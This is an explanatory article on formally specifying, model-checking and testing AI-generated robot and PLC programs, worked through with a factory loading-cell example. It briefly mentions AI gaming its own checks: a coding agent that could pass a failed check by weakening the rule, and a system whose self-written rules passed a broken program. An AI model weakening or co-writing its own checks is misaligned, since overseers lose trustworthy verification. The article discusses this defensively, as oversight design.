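The precise rule for the loading cell is that whenever the person is nearer than 1.04 metres, the arm is at rest within 0.4 seconds. "At rest" means moving at no more than 0.01 metres a second, because a speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero. In STL, the rule is G(*d* < 1.04 → F[0, 0.4] *v* ≤ 0.01), where *d* is the distance in metres and *v* is the arm's speed in metres a second.

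Suppose that 2.0 seconds into a test run the worker is 1.02 metres from the arm, and the controller records these speeds:

| Time (s) | Arm speed (m/s) | Margin: 0.01 − speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.99 |
| 2.1 | 1.0 | −0.99 |
| 2.2 | 0.7 | −0.69 |
| 2.3 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| 2.4 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.01, but too late |

A program can use STL to report whether the arm broke the rule and to give the run a score called robustness. The score is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. Its size indicates how far the signals are from the boundary between the two.

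For "eventually within 0.4 seconds", the score is the best margin in the window, here −0.09 at 2.4 seconds. An "if … then" rule holds if the condition is false or the consequence is true, so its score is the larger of those two margins. The condition would be false if the worker were at least 1.04 metres away, but the worker is 1.02 metres away, which gives a margin of 1.02 − 1.04 = −0.02. The robustness score at 2.0 seconds is max(−0.02, −0.09) = −0.02, which is negative and so a violation. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest in the whole run, so this one moment is enough to fail it.

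The speeds also show the cause, which is that the arm braked more gently than the calculation assumed. It slowed by 0.3 metres per second every tenth of a second, a deceleration of 3.0 metres per second squared, while the calculation assumed about 3.3. At the measured deceleration, the protective distance is 1.11 metres, so the number in the rule needs correcting as well as the arm.

The size of the score needs more care than its sign, because the formula compares −0.02 metres directly with −0.09 metres a second. If an engineer recorded the distance in millimetres, the comparison would become max(−20, −0.09), and the score for the same run would change from −0.02 to −0.09, though its sign would still be correct.

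The score also does not measure danger. If the arm had never braked, its best speed margin would have been −0.99, but the overall score would still have been −0.02, because moving the worker back two centimetres would still have been the smallest change that satisfied the rule. Engineers often divide each margin by a reference value, such as the protective distance or the arm's top speed, to remove the units. They still have to decide how many centimetres of distance should count as much as a given excess of speed. That choice can affect which run software identifies as the worst when it searches for the lowest score.

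### Loopholes

A rule can be precise and still permit the wrong behaviour. The loading-cell rule requires the arm to be at rest at some instant within 0.4 seconds, but not to stay at rest. An arm that stopped for an instant every 0.4 seconds would comply for as long as the worker stood beside it. If it could accelerate as hard as it was meant to brake, it could move about 13 centimetres between stops.

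A better version is "whenever the person has been nearer than 1.04 metres for the last 0.4 seconds, the arm is at rest". However, a worker who sways back and forth across the boundary keeps resetting the 0.4-second count, so the rule may never require the arm to stop. The integrator could fix this by letting the arm restart only once the worker has moved clearly further away, say to 1.2 metres.

Kim and colleagues had a similar problem on their production line. In two of 324 cable operations, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and then snapped in. While still vibrating, it briefly reached the fully inserted position. This triggered the success detector, so the controller ended the insertion, and the cable then settled back partly out of the hole. Their test was in effect "eventually inserted", but the task required the cable to still be inserted after the vibration stopped. They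 later added a repeated check.

A run can also satisfy an "if … then" rule because the condition never arises. For example, every run in a digital twin with no worker satisfies the rule "if a worker comes close, the arm stops", even if the arm cannot stop. Compliance reports should therefore include how often the condition was true.

### Contracts

A skill needs several rules, and they apply at different times. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), groups them into a contract of invariants, guards and abort conditions. The loading skill might have this one:

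| Part of the contract | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | In every state of the run | The arm moves at no more than 1.0 m/s |
| Guard | Before one particular action | Before the gripper opens over the fixture, the clamp sensor reports that the clamp has closed |
| Abort condition | Throughout, and it halts the run if it becomes true | The gripper presses on anything with more than 60 newtons |

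The invariant is needed because the figure of 1.04 metres is valid only if the arm moves at no more than 1.0 metres a second. The contract therefore has to limit speed as well as distance. Software can check a planned sequence of actions against the contract before the arm moves, then monitor the same conditions during the run. In SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues built, a violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt.

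SafeGate derives its contracts from hazards. A language model examines a command for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. It first considers the command alone, then adds a description of the surroundings, then adds what is known about the person. Software links each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, and the template supplies the conditions. A fixed set of rules then authorises the command, rejects it or refers it back to a person. If a hazard has no template, someone has to write one before the robot may proceed.

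Obi and colleagues designed SafeGate this way because a check against prewritten rules finds only what an engineer thought of. On their benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised 93 percent of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe ones. SafeGate may not reject every unsafe command in a factory, because the same team assembled the benchmark and wrote the first templates, which it based on a standard for personal care robots. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28 percent of the commands the researchers considered ambiguous. In the loading cell, "load the parts from the new tray" would be ambiguous if the parts might have come straight from a furnace.

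### When a language model writes the specification

Writing formal rules by hand is slow, so developers also use language models to translate plain instructions into them. A translation can be valid and usable by a planner but still fail to match the instruction. If someone asks the system to load every part except the last, which quality control wants to inspect, the model may write the goal "the tray is empty". A planner can then produce a plan that correctly meets this goal but loads the last part too.

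*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave models descriptions of simple puzzles, such as restacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, and asked them to write each puzzle in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which states the starting situation and the goal in a form that planning software can solve. To score an answer, they converted it and a known correct version into graphs of objects and facts, added every fact that the goal implied, and tested whether the two graphs matched. This accepts correct answers that are worded differently, which a text comparison would reject.

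The software could read 96.1 percent of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent matched the intended problem. An engineer who accepted every solvable file would have been wrong nearly three times out of four. Some of the errors were technical. The models often assigned categories to objects in puzzles that had no categories, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error. The best model in the study, which the researchers had trained on the task, matched the intended problem 34.2 percent of the time.

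Those models are old, so their figures are a poor guide to how often current models err. More recent work tends to measure something easier. In VASO, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write skills that each included an LTL rule, then checked whether the rule was consistent with a fixed set of safety rules. At first 89 percent of the rules were consistent, and 97 percent were after one round of correction. But a rule counts as consistent if at least one imaginable run satisfies both it and all the safety rules. "The arm never stops moving" is consistent with "the arm stops when a person is near", because both hold in a run where nobody comes near. The check only detects contradictions, so a rule that misrepresents the request can still pass.

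The graph comparison in Planetarium can detect that, but it needs a correct translation to compare with, and a factory that already had one wouldn't need another. Developers can ask for several translations and keep the version that most of them agree on, which removes random slips. This vote doesn't help when the instruction leaves something out, because every translation will leave it out too. In Obi and colleagues' simulations, SELP, which derives its constraints from the wording of the command, authorised all ten tasks that were hazardous because of missing information.

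### Requirements that resist a formula

If the loading cell's customer wants the robot to handle parts gently, an engineer can limit the grip force to 15 newtons, limit the arm's acceleration and require that parts touch the fixture at no more than 0.05 metres per second. The arm could stay within all three limits and still drag a polished face across the edge of the tray. A rule against dragging would help, but the engineer would only know to add it after someone had seen a scratch. A policy trained to satisfy the three limits may also be more likely to produce such a motion than a person who understands why the limits are there.

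The factory in Kim and colleagues' study required each solder joint to hold a load of 2.5 kilograms for a minute and to have an electrical resistance within a set range. The researchers then showed 50 people six motors that had passed these tests, two soldered by the robot and four by human workers, and asked them to choose the two with the best-looking joints. The robot's motors received 78 of the 100 votes, compared with about 33 expected by chance. People could thus see differences in quality that the tests had not captured. The researchers note that inspectors routinely use a joint's appearance as a first sign of good work.

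Measurable limits cover only part of some safety requirements. For example, a robot arm that swings towards a worker and stops just outside the protective distance complies with the limit, but the worker may still flinch and fall. For these requirements, the specification can state the limits, record what they leave out, and name a person to judge those parts.

### Who should approve the specification

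The AI system that wrote the skill shouldn't give final approval to its specification, because a misreading of the task would then appear in both the skill and the specification. The integrator carries out the risk assessment, and so is well placed to approve the safety rules and the measurements they are based on. The engineer responsible for the machining step can approve the definition of a successful load. The worker who refills the tray should see both the rules and the definition, since she may be the only person who knows that she sometimes leans across the fixture to reach the far corner.

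Whoever approves the safety rules also has to approve the definitions used in them. VASO keeps its general safety rules fixed, but a language model writes and revises the code that turns sensor readings into statements such as "person observed". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if that code is correct. If the code reported a person only when the camera detected a face, the arm would keep moving behind a worker who had turned away, even though the safety rule had not changed.

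Few of these people read temporal logic, but they can judge examples. The integrator could show them the run with the late stop, the arm that lurches every 0.4 seconds and the cable that springs back out, and ask which should pass. Once they agree, the integrator should store the rules and definitions where the coding agent can't edit them, because the agent could otherwise get past a failed check by weakening the rule.

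## What can be proved about a generated skill before it runs?

Once people have approved a rule, software can check a generated program against it before the arm moves. A successful test run shows only that the program satisfied the rule that time. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a model of the program satisfies the rule in every case the model covers. Model checking is a widely used method in which software explores every sequence of events the model allows.

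### Searching every path

Suppose a coding agent has written a routine for the loading cell that checks for a hand in the fixture and closes the clamp if it finds none. The rule is that the clamp must never close while a hand is there.

The first step is to turn the routine into states, each of which records everything the rule depends on. Here the routine has three stages (checking, ready to close, and closing), and a hand is either in the fixture or not, which gives six states. The next step is to list the transitions, which are the possible moves from one state to another. The program determines the next stage, but the worker can reach in or withdraw at any moment, so the model allows both.

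| State | Stage | Hand in the fixture? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking | No | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Checking | Yes | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Ready to close | No | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | Ready to close | Yes | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | Closing | No | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Closing | Yes | 1 or 2 |

Software then labels each state with the basic statements true in it, such as "hand in fixture" and "clamp closing". The rule forbids any state with both labels, which here means state 6. Starting from state 1, the model checker follows every transition and records each state it reaches. It finds the path 1 → 4 → 6, in which the program checks for a hand and detects none, the worker reaches in, and the clamp closes on her hand.

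Engineers call such a path a counterexample, and a coding agent can use it to repair the program. A second check just before closing would not be enough, because the model checker would find a path on which the hand arrives after that check. A better repair is to add a sliding gate between the worker and the fixture, which the program locks before it checks for a hand. No hand can arrive while the gate is locked, so state 1 no longer leads to state 4 and state 3 no longer leads to state 6. The search now runs out of new states without reaching state 6, which completes the proof.

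For rules with "eventually", the checker instead searches for a loop that the cell could repeat forever without the required event happening. In the table, state 2 can repeat forever, so the checker would report that the clamp may never close. The model includes no assumption that the worker will eventually withdraw her hand, and the engineer has to decide whether to add one.

Physical trials could easily miss the original fault. Suppose the gap between checking and closing lasts 50 milliseconds, the arm loads 120 parts an hour, and a hand enters the fixture at a random moment once an hour. The gaps total 6 seconds an hour, so each entry has a 1 in 600 chance of falling into one. A 100-hour trial would have about an 85 percent chance of missing the fault.

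Every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, though, so 40 such facts allow about a trillion combinations. Symbolic model checkers can handle many large models by using formulas to represent whole sets of states. Engineers also simplify the model, for example by reducing the arm's exact position to "near the fixture" or "away from it".

### Checking the plans that a skill produces

VASO, a system Yang and colleagues built for a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, uses model checking to improve AI-written skills. After the consistency check on a skill's own rule, a language model uses the skill to write a plan, such as a loop that drives forward until the camera detects a person. Software converts the plan into states and transitions, and the model checker NuSMV checks them against the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, a language model receives the name of that rule and rewrites the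 skill. The correction goes into the skill, so later plans can benefit from it too.

Yang and colleagues used 11 rules, five for the wheeled robot and six for the quadcopter. The rules included requirements that the wheeled robot stop at the step after it observed a person and stay below 0.5 metres a second, and that the quadcopter stay below 10 metres. They report 97.2 percent compliance across 400 plans after refinement, which took fewer than 100 samples and under 20 minutes per skill. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the refined skills' compliance as about 95 or 96.6 percent.

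Those figures are the average share of rules that a plan satisfied, not the share of plans that satisfied every rule. If each plan faced five rules and no plan broke more than one, 97.2 percent compliance would mean that 14 percent of plans broke a rule. Yang and colleagues chart the scores for each of the 11 rules but do not report how severe the remaining violations were.

They do describe two failures that refinement corrected. In one plan, a quadcopter climbed at a metre a second for 10 seconds, reached the height limit, and kept rising slightly until the next command. Halving the climb speed fixed it. In another, the wheeled robot stopped when it detected a person or obstacle and did not move again after the way was clear. Each failure counts as one broken rule in the score, although the first could cause a collision and the second mostly wastes time.

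A factory could reject any plan in which the model checker finds a violation, and ask for another before running anything. The greater danger comes from plans that pass because the checker's model is wrong.

The refined skills also worked fairly well on new instructions. Yang and colleagues tested four skills on five instructions each, none of which they had used in refinement. The plans satisfied 92 to 100 percent of the rules and completed 80 to 96 percent of the tasks. However, VASO checks only skills that run one after another. In the loading cell, the arm and the clamp can move at the same time, so checking each separately could miss a collision between them.

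### Checking a plan against a contract

SafeGate checks a plan against the invariants, guards and abort conditions in its safety contract. In Obi and colleagues' method, software works through the plan one action at a time and records the expected state after each: where the robot is, what it holds, which doors are open and how near people are. It then compares these states with the contract. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.

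The check uses Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions all true. To prove that a plan is safe, engineers have the solver search for values that would make it unsafe. If none exist, the plan is safe in every case the model covers.

Suppose the gripper's palm in the loading cell descends to 52 millimetres above the tray. Parts are 40 to 50 millimetres tall, and dirt can raise a part by up to 3 millimetres. The palm must not touch the part, so an engineer uses the solver to search those ranges for a part height *h* and a dirt thickness *t* for which *h* + *t* ≥ 52. The solver might return *h* = 50 and *t* = 2. Tests with the tallest part on a clean tray and with a 45-millimetre part on the dirtiest tray would both have passed.

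SafeGate's published results give little evidence of how well this stage works. The benchmark of 230 commands tested only the earlier stages, which decide whether a command may reach the planner. The researchers ran the whole system on a physical robot but report those results without figures.

SafeGate blocked every unsafe command in the benchmark, but it also held back 6 of the 83 safe ones, asking for clarification on four and rejecting two. Two general-purpose language models given the same commands also authorised none of the unsafe ones, but GPT-4o held back 40 of the safe commands and Gemini 2.5 Flash held back 73. A system that refused every command would also authorise nothing unsafe, so SafeGate's useful result is that it held back so few safe ones. In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated household scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so the test could not show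 how often it holds back safe commands.

Even on the benchmark, no errors in 100 unsafe commands is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent.

### Why large policies resist proof

A model checker needs stages it can list, but a VLA is a single large calculation and has none. For small neural networks, engineers can still often use a solver to determine whether any input within a stated range leads to a forbidden action.

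Proofs get harder as the network grows. In a common design, each unit is either active or inactive depending on the input, and in the worst case a solver has to consider every combination. A network with 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers can often rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but current tools cannot do this for a network the size of a VLA.

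The rule "if the image shows a hand, stop" is also hard to state precisely. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, and nobody knows how to write down exactly which combinations show a hand. Without that definition, a solver cannot check the rule, however much computing power it has.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid both problems by splitting the policy in two. In their system, FEARL, a large model condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network, the safety module, combines this list with readings from distance or position sensors and chooses the action. The safety module is small enough to verify, with two layers of 32 units.

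The rules refer only to the sensor readings, for example "if the space ahead is short, do not drive forward". The safety module must satisfy them for every list of numbers the large model could send. If the large model misclassifies a person as an open doorway, the safety module should still keep the robot from driving forward, provided the distance sensor detects the person.

Verification software divides the possible inputs into box-shaped regions and certifies those in which the module obeys the rules. For inputs outside the certified regions, a filter called a shield replaces unsafe actions while the robot is running. In simulation, verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and FEARL produced these results:

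| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Violation rate without the shield | Violation rate with it | Success without the shield | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc moving around a flat arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, off-the-shelf VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation on four legs | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

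The shield changed only about 1 percent of the VLA's actions, but the VLA's task success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Changing a few actions at critical moments can evidently stop a robot from reaching its goal.

Corsi and colleagues then tried a variant on a physical wheeled robot for 18 episodes. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 percent of episodes with or without the shield. It collided in 27.8 percent without the shield and in none with it. This is encouraging, but 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 percent.

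FEARL's certificate is also weaker than the proof about the clamp, because the software samples points within each region and so gives only a statistical guarantee. In the simulated tasks, the researchers aimed for 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified inputs break a rule. That percentage is a share of possible inputs and does not directly measure how often the robot would break a rule in operation. A robot that worked mostly beside walls, for example, could receive those few bad inputs much of the time.

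Another assumption is that the sensors detect whatever matters. The simulated indoor robot measured distance along 11 beams across a half-circle. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are 18 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 31 centimetres one metre away, where a person's arm could fit. Each rule also links a reading to forbidden actions in a single step, so someone has to choose those actions correctly for the robot's real speed and braking.

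All of FEARL's tests involved robots moving around without touching anything. The loading arm has to approach the fixture and make contact, and a distance sensor may give the same reading for a metal part and a finger. Engineers could use the method to prove that the arm slows down near any object, but not that it grips the right one. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, giving the example of a rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table, which requires the system to recognise the glass.

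### Programs for factory controllers

The arm's program might only request that the clamp close. A programmable logic controller (PLC) often operates the clamp itself. This industrial computer reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs many times a second. AI systems write PLC programs too. These programs mostly combine on-off signals, counters and timers, so they seem ideal for formal verification.

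LLM4PLC, an early attempt published in 2024, passed generated code through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and used their error messages to improve the next version. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the pass rate rose from 47 to 72 percent in experiments on a real manufacturing testbed. Newer models write better code, and researchers have since examined whether programs that pass such checks work as intended.

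*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project with staff from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, tested this on 65 tasks set in existing plant projects. Each program received a static score and a dynamic score. The static score measured whether the program text had required features, such as particular function calls and constants. For the dynamic score, the researchers ran the program on a live controller and compared its outputs with those of a reference program.

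| System, averaged over seven language models | Static score (0–100) | Dynamic score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 81.6 | 52.2 |

LLM4PLC had the best static score of the three older systems and the worst dynamic score. Part of the gap arises because a program that doesn't compile can still earn static points but gets zero for its behaviour. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, nearly every program compiled, but the older systems still had dynamic scores of only 55 to 64, compared with static scores of 86 to 89. The dynamic score requires an exact match with the reference, so it can penalise a program that behaves acceptably in a different way.

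One of the tasks, set in a refinery, shows an error that reading the program text can miss. A controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. A draft from SemaPLC compiled but used 2500 for both. The error appeared when the live test simulated low flow, and the coding agent corrected the program and reran the checks.

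Tu and colleagues also used a model checker to judge 117 smaller tasks, but first had to revise 53 of them to correct wrong constants, contradictory rules and tautologies. A tautology, such as "the clamp is open or it is not open", is true of every program, so proving it establishes nothing. A program passed if the checker proved at least 80 percent of its rules, so SemaPLC's average pass rate of 72.6 percent includes programs with rules that the checker disproved or could not decide.

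The verification tools did especially badly on programs with timers. In a separate analysis of 32 such generated programs, the tools could not decide any of the 174 rules, mostly because they did not support the code or could not translate it. Many factory programs use timers, for example to wait for a clamp to settle. An undecided rule is not evidence that the program is faulty, but it leaves the engineer without proof that the program follows the rule.

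In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to simulated equipment. One program told a gripper to close, waited for a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper closed slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift rose without the workpiece. The commands were in the right order, so a rule that checked only their order would have passed the program. A better rule would require a signal that the gripper is holding the workpiece before the lift moves.

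Their benchmark has 100 tasks, which yield 473 combinations of task and operating condition. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 percent of the easy cases, which involve a single function, but only 24.51 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. On hard motion-control tasks, its programs broke a safety constraint in 65 percent of the runs. The simulated equipment has no contact forces, and the researchers have not compared it with physical machines, so these rates are only a rough guide to performance in a real factory.

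The team adapted four systems that add verification to code generation, including LLM4PLC and SemaPLC, and results improved on some groups of tasks but worsened on others. In one case, Agents4PLC generated both a program for handing over a workpiece and the rules for checking it. The program passed the check but never completed the handover. The proof was valid, but the program and the rules reflected the same misunderstanding. Both required the receiving device to confirm receipt before the gripper let go, but the device could confirm receipt only after the gripper had let go.

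An independent check can avoid this. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes one for setting up sensors, which includes determining their polarity. In the loading cell, polarity would decide whether a high signal from the clamp sensor means "closed" or "open". A small language model could propose a set-up plan, but only a separate acceptance layer could release it. This layer used fixed rules and released a plan only if it could derive the necessary facts from the written requirements.

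In the first test, 22 of the tasks that went to the model had no answer because the requirements left out needed information. The model invented a plan for 21 of them, and the acceptance layer rejected all 21. The layer released 83 plans in that test, and none were wrong. In a later test with 252 new tasks, it released 146 plans, and one was wrong.

The study supports preventing the model that writes a plan from also releasing it, but offers only weak support for using the model at all. When the researchers reran the first test without the model, the system released plans for the same 83 tasks, so the model had added risk for the acceptance layer to remove without adding any plans. Both tests also assumed an ideal user, so a real installer's mistakes could raise the error rate.

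### How the clamp could still close on a hand

The proof about the loading cell is correct with the locked gate in place, but the worker may still get hurt. Li and colleagues point out that a verified program can act unsafely when its information about the world is wrong or an action's effect differs from the one in the model.

The first of these problems arises if the sensor misses a hand, because the table of states treats "the program detects a hand" and "a hand is in the fixture" as the same fact. Suppose that once an hour a hand in a dark glove is in the fixture when the program checks, and that the sensor misses one such hand in a thousand. The clamp would then close on a hand about once every thousand hours, which is more than a thousand times as often as PL d allows.

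The code that turns sensor readings into labels can cause the same kind of error. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a quadcopter has a speed limit of 1 metre a second. The generated code calculated speed from the two horizontal components, 0.8 and 0.6, and got exactly 1.0. It left out a vertical component of 0.5, which brings the true speed to 1.12. The model checker approved the plan, but rejected it once the researchers supplied correct code. Replacing the generated labelling code with handwritten code changed the final score by less than 1 percent, so such errors seem to have been rare in their tests. Even a rare error matters, because it can lead the checker to certify an unsafe plan as safe.

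The second problem is that the model of an action can be wrong. In the repaired clamp model, the gate locks instantly. If the real lock takes 0.3 seconds to engage and the program doesn't wait for confirmation, the worker has 0.3 seconds to reach past the gate. The path from state 1 to state 4, which the model rules out, then still exists in the factory.

A proof can also succeed because the rule leaves something out. The rule about the clamp does not cover the arm, which could press the worker's hand against the fixture without the clamp moving. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of PLC programs in which sabotaged programs that never finish running would have satisfied the obvious safety rule for a valve. A program stuck in a loop may never open the valve at the wrong time, but it can't respond to an emergency.

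Engineers can add some of these failures to the model. If they added a transition in which a hand is present but the sensor misses it, the model checker would again find a path to state 6. From that path, the integrator can see which assumption the worker's safety depends on, and therefore what to measure.

### Which rules are worth proving

Li and colleagues argue that small, stable requirements are easier to specify and enforce than the intent behind each new instruction. Their examples are speed limits, workspace boundaries and geofences, which are areas that a robot may not enter or leave. The argument holds only if the system can measure the relevant quantities and control the relevant actions.

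Such rules also save work because they can be reused across skills. The integrator has to define a rule such as "the gripper opens only after the clamp sensor reports that the clamp has closed" only once. If an AI system then delivers thirty loading skills in an afternoon, software can check that rule on every skill with readable code, with little extra work and no physical trials. A rule about the correct way to load one unusual part would need new definitions and approval for that part alone.

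Li and colleagues describe a method that converts generated robot programs into state models, checks them, and proves that, under stated assumptions, combinations of the checked programs also obey the rules. A factory that reused a verified picking skill with a verified placing skill might not have to verify the combination from scratch.

Formal methods can also show that a request is impossible. Lang2LTL, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, translates navigation commands into temporal logic. In a test with a four-legged robot, it correctly interpreted 52 commands and stopped on the 12 that no plan could satisfy. Code as Policies handled 23 of the 52 acceptably and did not explicitly identify the impossible ones, although it handled unfamiliar wording better than Lang2LTL.

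Li and colleagues report that when attackers tried to trick a robot into dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard's fixed rules reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92 percent to below 3 percent. RoboGuard did much worse on the SafeGate benchmark, which included hazards that its rules did not cover.

A commercial product for programming industrial robots already uses model checking. *Robotizr and AI-MATTERS* (2025) describes work by the Italian research institute FBK with Robotizr, an automation company whose customers program robot arms by arranging visual blocks on a tablet. FBK's software translates each program into a formal model, then uses the model checker nuXmv and the code analyser Kratos to find unsafe motions, inconsistencies and unreachable blocks. Users see the warnings in the same visual interface.

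FBK says that the project improved safety and reliability but gives no figures for faults found, faults missed or false alarms. People, not AI systems, write the programs on Robotizr's platform. The approach might still suit a coding agent restricted to the same blocks, because engineers would have to define each block's behaviour only once. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that could write any Python code.

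For the loading cell, a good candidate for proof is that the program never commands the arm to move faster than 1.0 metres a second, because the protective distance of 1.04 metres depends on that limit. The proof would cover only the commanded speed, so someone still has to measure the speed the arm reaches.

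## What do tests prove when AI also built the simulator?

A proof can show that a program never commands the arm to exceed a speed limit, but not that the gripper will hold an oily part. Engineers run tests to check things like grip. Each test needs an environment in which the skill runs, a set of trials and a way to judge the results, and an AI system can now supply all three.

Suppose a coding agent delivers a loading skill with a report of 1,000 simulated loads, all successful. The skill might still fail in the factory because real parts are more slippery than the simulated ones, because every trial started with a full tray, or because the judge accepted parts leaning on the rim of the fixture.

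### Errors in the simulated world

A wrong friction value in the twin can let a bad grip pass, as with the oily half-kilogram part described earlier. It can also make a bad skill score higher than a good one. Suppose the AI system compares a fast skill that uses that 15-newton grip with a slower skill that presses twice as hard. Both hold the part in the twin, so the AI system scores the fast skill higher and discards the slower one. When the part is oily, the fast skill drops it, but the slower skill would have held it, because its grip can support 6 newtons and the part weighs 4.9.

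*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of the world as exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if one policy earns a higher expected score than another in the first model but a lower one in the second. The more skills an AI system tries in the twin, the more chances it has to find one that scores well only there.

Mass errors can have the same effect. If the AI system models a steel part as aluminium, the simulated part weighs 4.9 newtons and the real one about 14. With dry parts and a friction coefficient of 0.3, a 15-newton grip can support 9 newtons, so the gripper holds the part in the simulation but drops it in the factory.

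Simulated tests can also overstate the success rate if the simulator understates sensor errors. Suppose a part seats correctly if the arm places it within 3 millimetres of the centre of the fixture, and the only error comes from the camera. If the camera's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre in the simulator but 3 millimetres in reality, 99.7 percent of loads succeed in simulation and only 68 percent succeed on the real robot. Even if the simulated noise were accurate, a knock that shifted the real camera's readings by 2 millimetres would reduce the real success rate to 84 percent.

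*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that repairs robot programs in simulation. One of its tasks shows how sensitive a skill can be to measured distances. A program for putting tools into matching slots succeeded in 41 of 47 simulated trials with accurate depth measurements. Another version, developed separately with less accurate measurements, succeeded in 2 of 32. The programs also differed in other ways, so depth may not explain the whole gap.

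### How often simulated success carries over to the robot

Sun and colleagues also tested programs on a physical two-armed robot. For each of eight tasks, a person steered the robot through the task once, and an AI-assisted process rebuilt the scene in simulation from that demonstration. The coding agent developed a program in the rebuilt scene. Without changing the program further, the researchers then ran it ten times in simulation and ten times on the robot.

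The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 physical ones. Each task had one or two fewer successes on the robot than in simulation, so the simulation gave a fair idea of which tasks were hard. On the robot, moving an apple to a bowl worked in 9 of 10 trials, and sweeping a block into a dustpan worked in 4 of 10. Of the 18 physical failures, eight happened during contact, mainly when the brush lost the block or a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. Six began with perception errors, such as those caused by reflections. In the other four, sensing errors made the program end a stage too early or too late.

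In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rebuilt each scene from a video of the workspace, using the robot's known size to set the scale, and revised it until it passed an automatic visual check. The check required, among other things, an average depth error below 15 centimetres. All 18 scenes passed, with an average error of about 8 centimetres. That error is larger than the height of a part in the loading cell, and the reference depths were also estimated from the video. Another agent decided which objects could move and tested some of their physical behaviour, but the researchers call its classifications hypotheses, not measurements.

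The programs solved 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also worked on the robot. With only ten tasks, the true rate of transfer could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. The AI agent also stayed involved on the robot, where it could take new images, adjust its actions and retry, so the results don't show how often an unsupervised program would transfer.

Totals can hide disagreements between simulation and robot on individual trials. *RESET* (2026) compares the two trial by trial. After each physical trial, the researchers recovered the objects' starting positions from the first camera image, reproduced them in simulation and ran the same program there. The outcomes matched in 95 percent of 80 trials on one robot and 90 percent on another.

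The 95 percent agreement is weak evidence that the simulator could predict failures, because that robot succeeded in 73 of its 80 trials. A simulator in which every trial succeeded would have agreed with it 91 percent of the time. The simulator could have missed four of the robot's seven failures and still reached 95 percent. The other robot succeeded in only 76 percent of its trials, so its 90 percent agreement is better evidence. On a humanoid robot, success fell from 84 percent in simulation to 33 percent in reality.

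Failures in simulation can be useful even when successes are unreliable. Li and colleagues tested policies from HARBOR, which uses a team of AI agents to set up robot training. They report that the policies succeeded in at most 2 of 10 physical trials per task when the agents had used the simulator MJLab, and in 4 to 9 when the agents had used three other simulators. Most of the MJLab policies had already done badly in simulation, so an engineer could have rejected those without using the robot. The survey also describes a system that runs generated code for ABB robots in ABB's simulator. These simulated runs exposed unreachable targets and a wrong release height for a suction gripper, which earlier checks of the code had missed.

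### Correcting the simulation with physical trials

A few physical trials can improve the simulator. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent first built a toolbox of robot functions in simulation, then adapted it during five physical trials per task. After each trial, the system replayed the same program in simulation. If the replay didn't reproduce the relevant behaviour, the agent edited the simulator and tried again. It then tested several possible repairs in the corrected simulator and chose one for the next physical trial.

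The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time. The researchers then froze the toolbox and ran ten new trials of each task. The robot succeeded in 26 of the 30, putting plates into a tote all ten times, folding a towel eight times and scanning barcodes eight times. The researchers also tried four alternatives, none of which succeeded more than three times.

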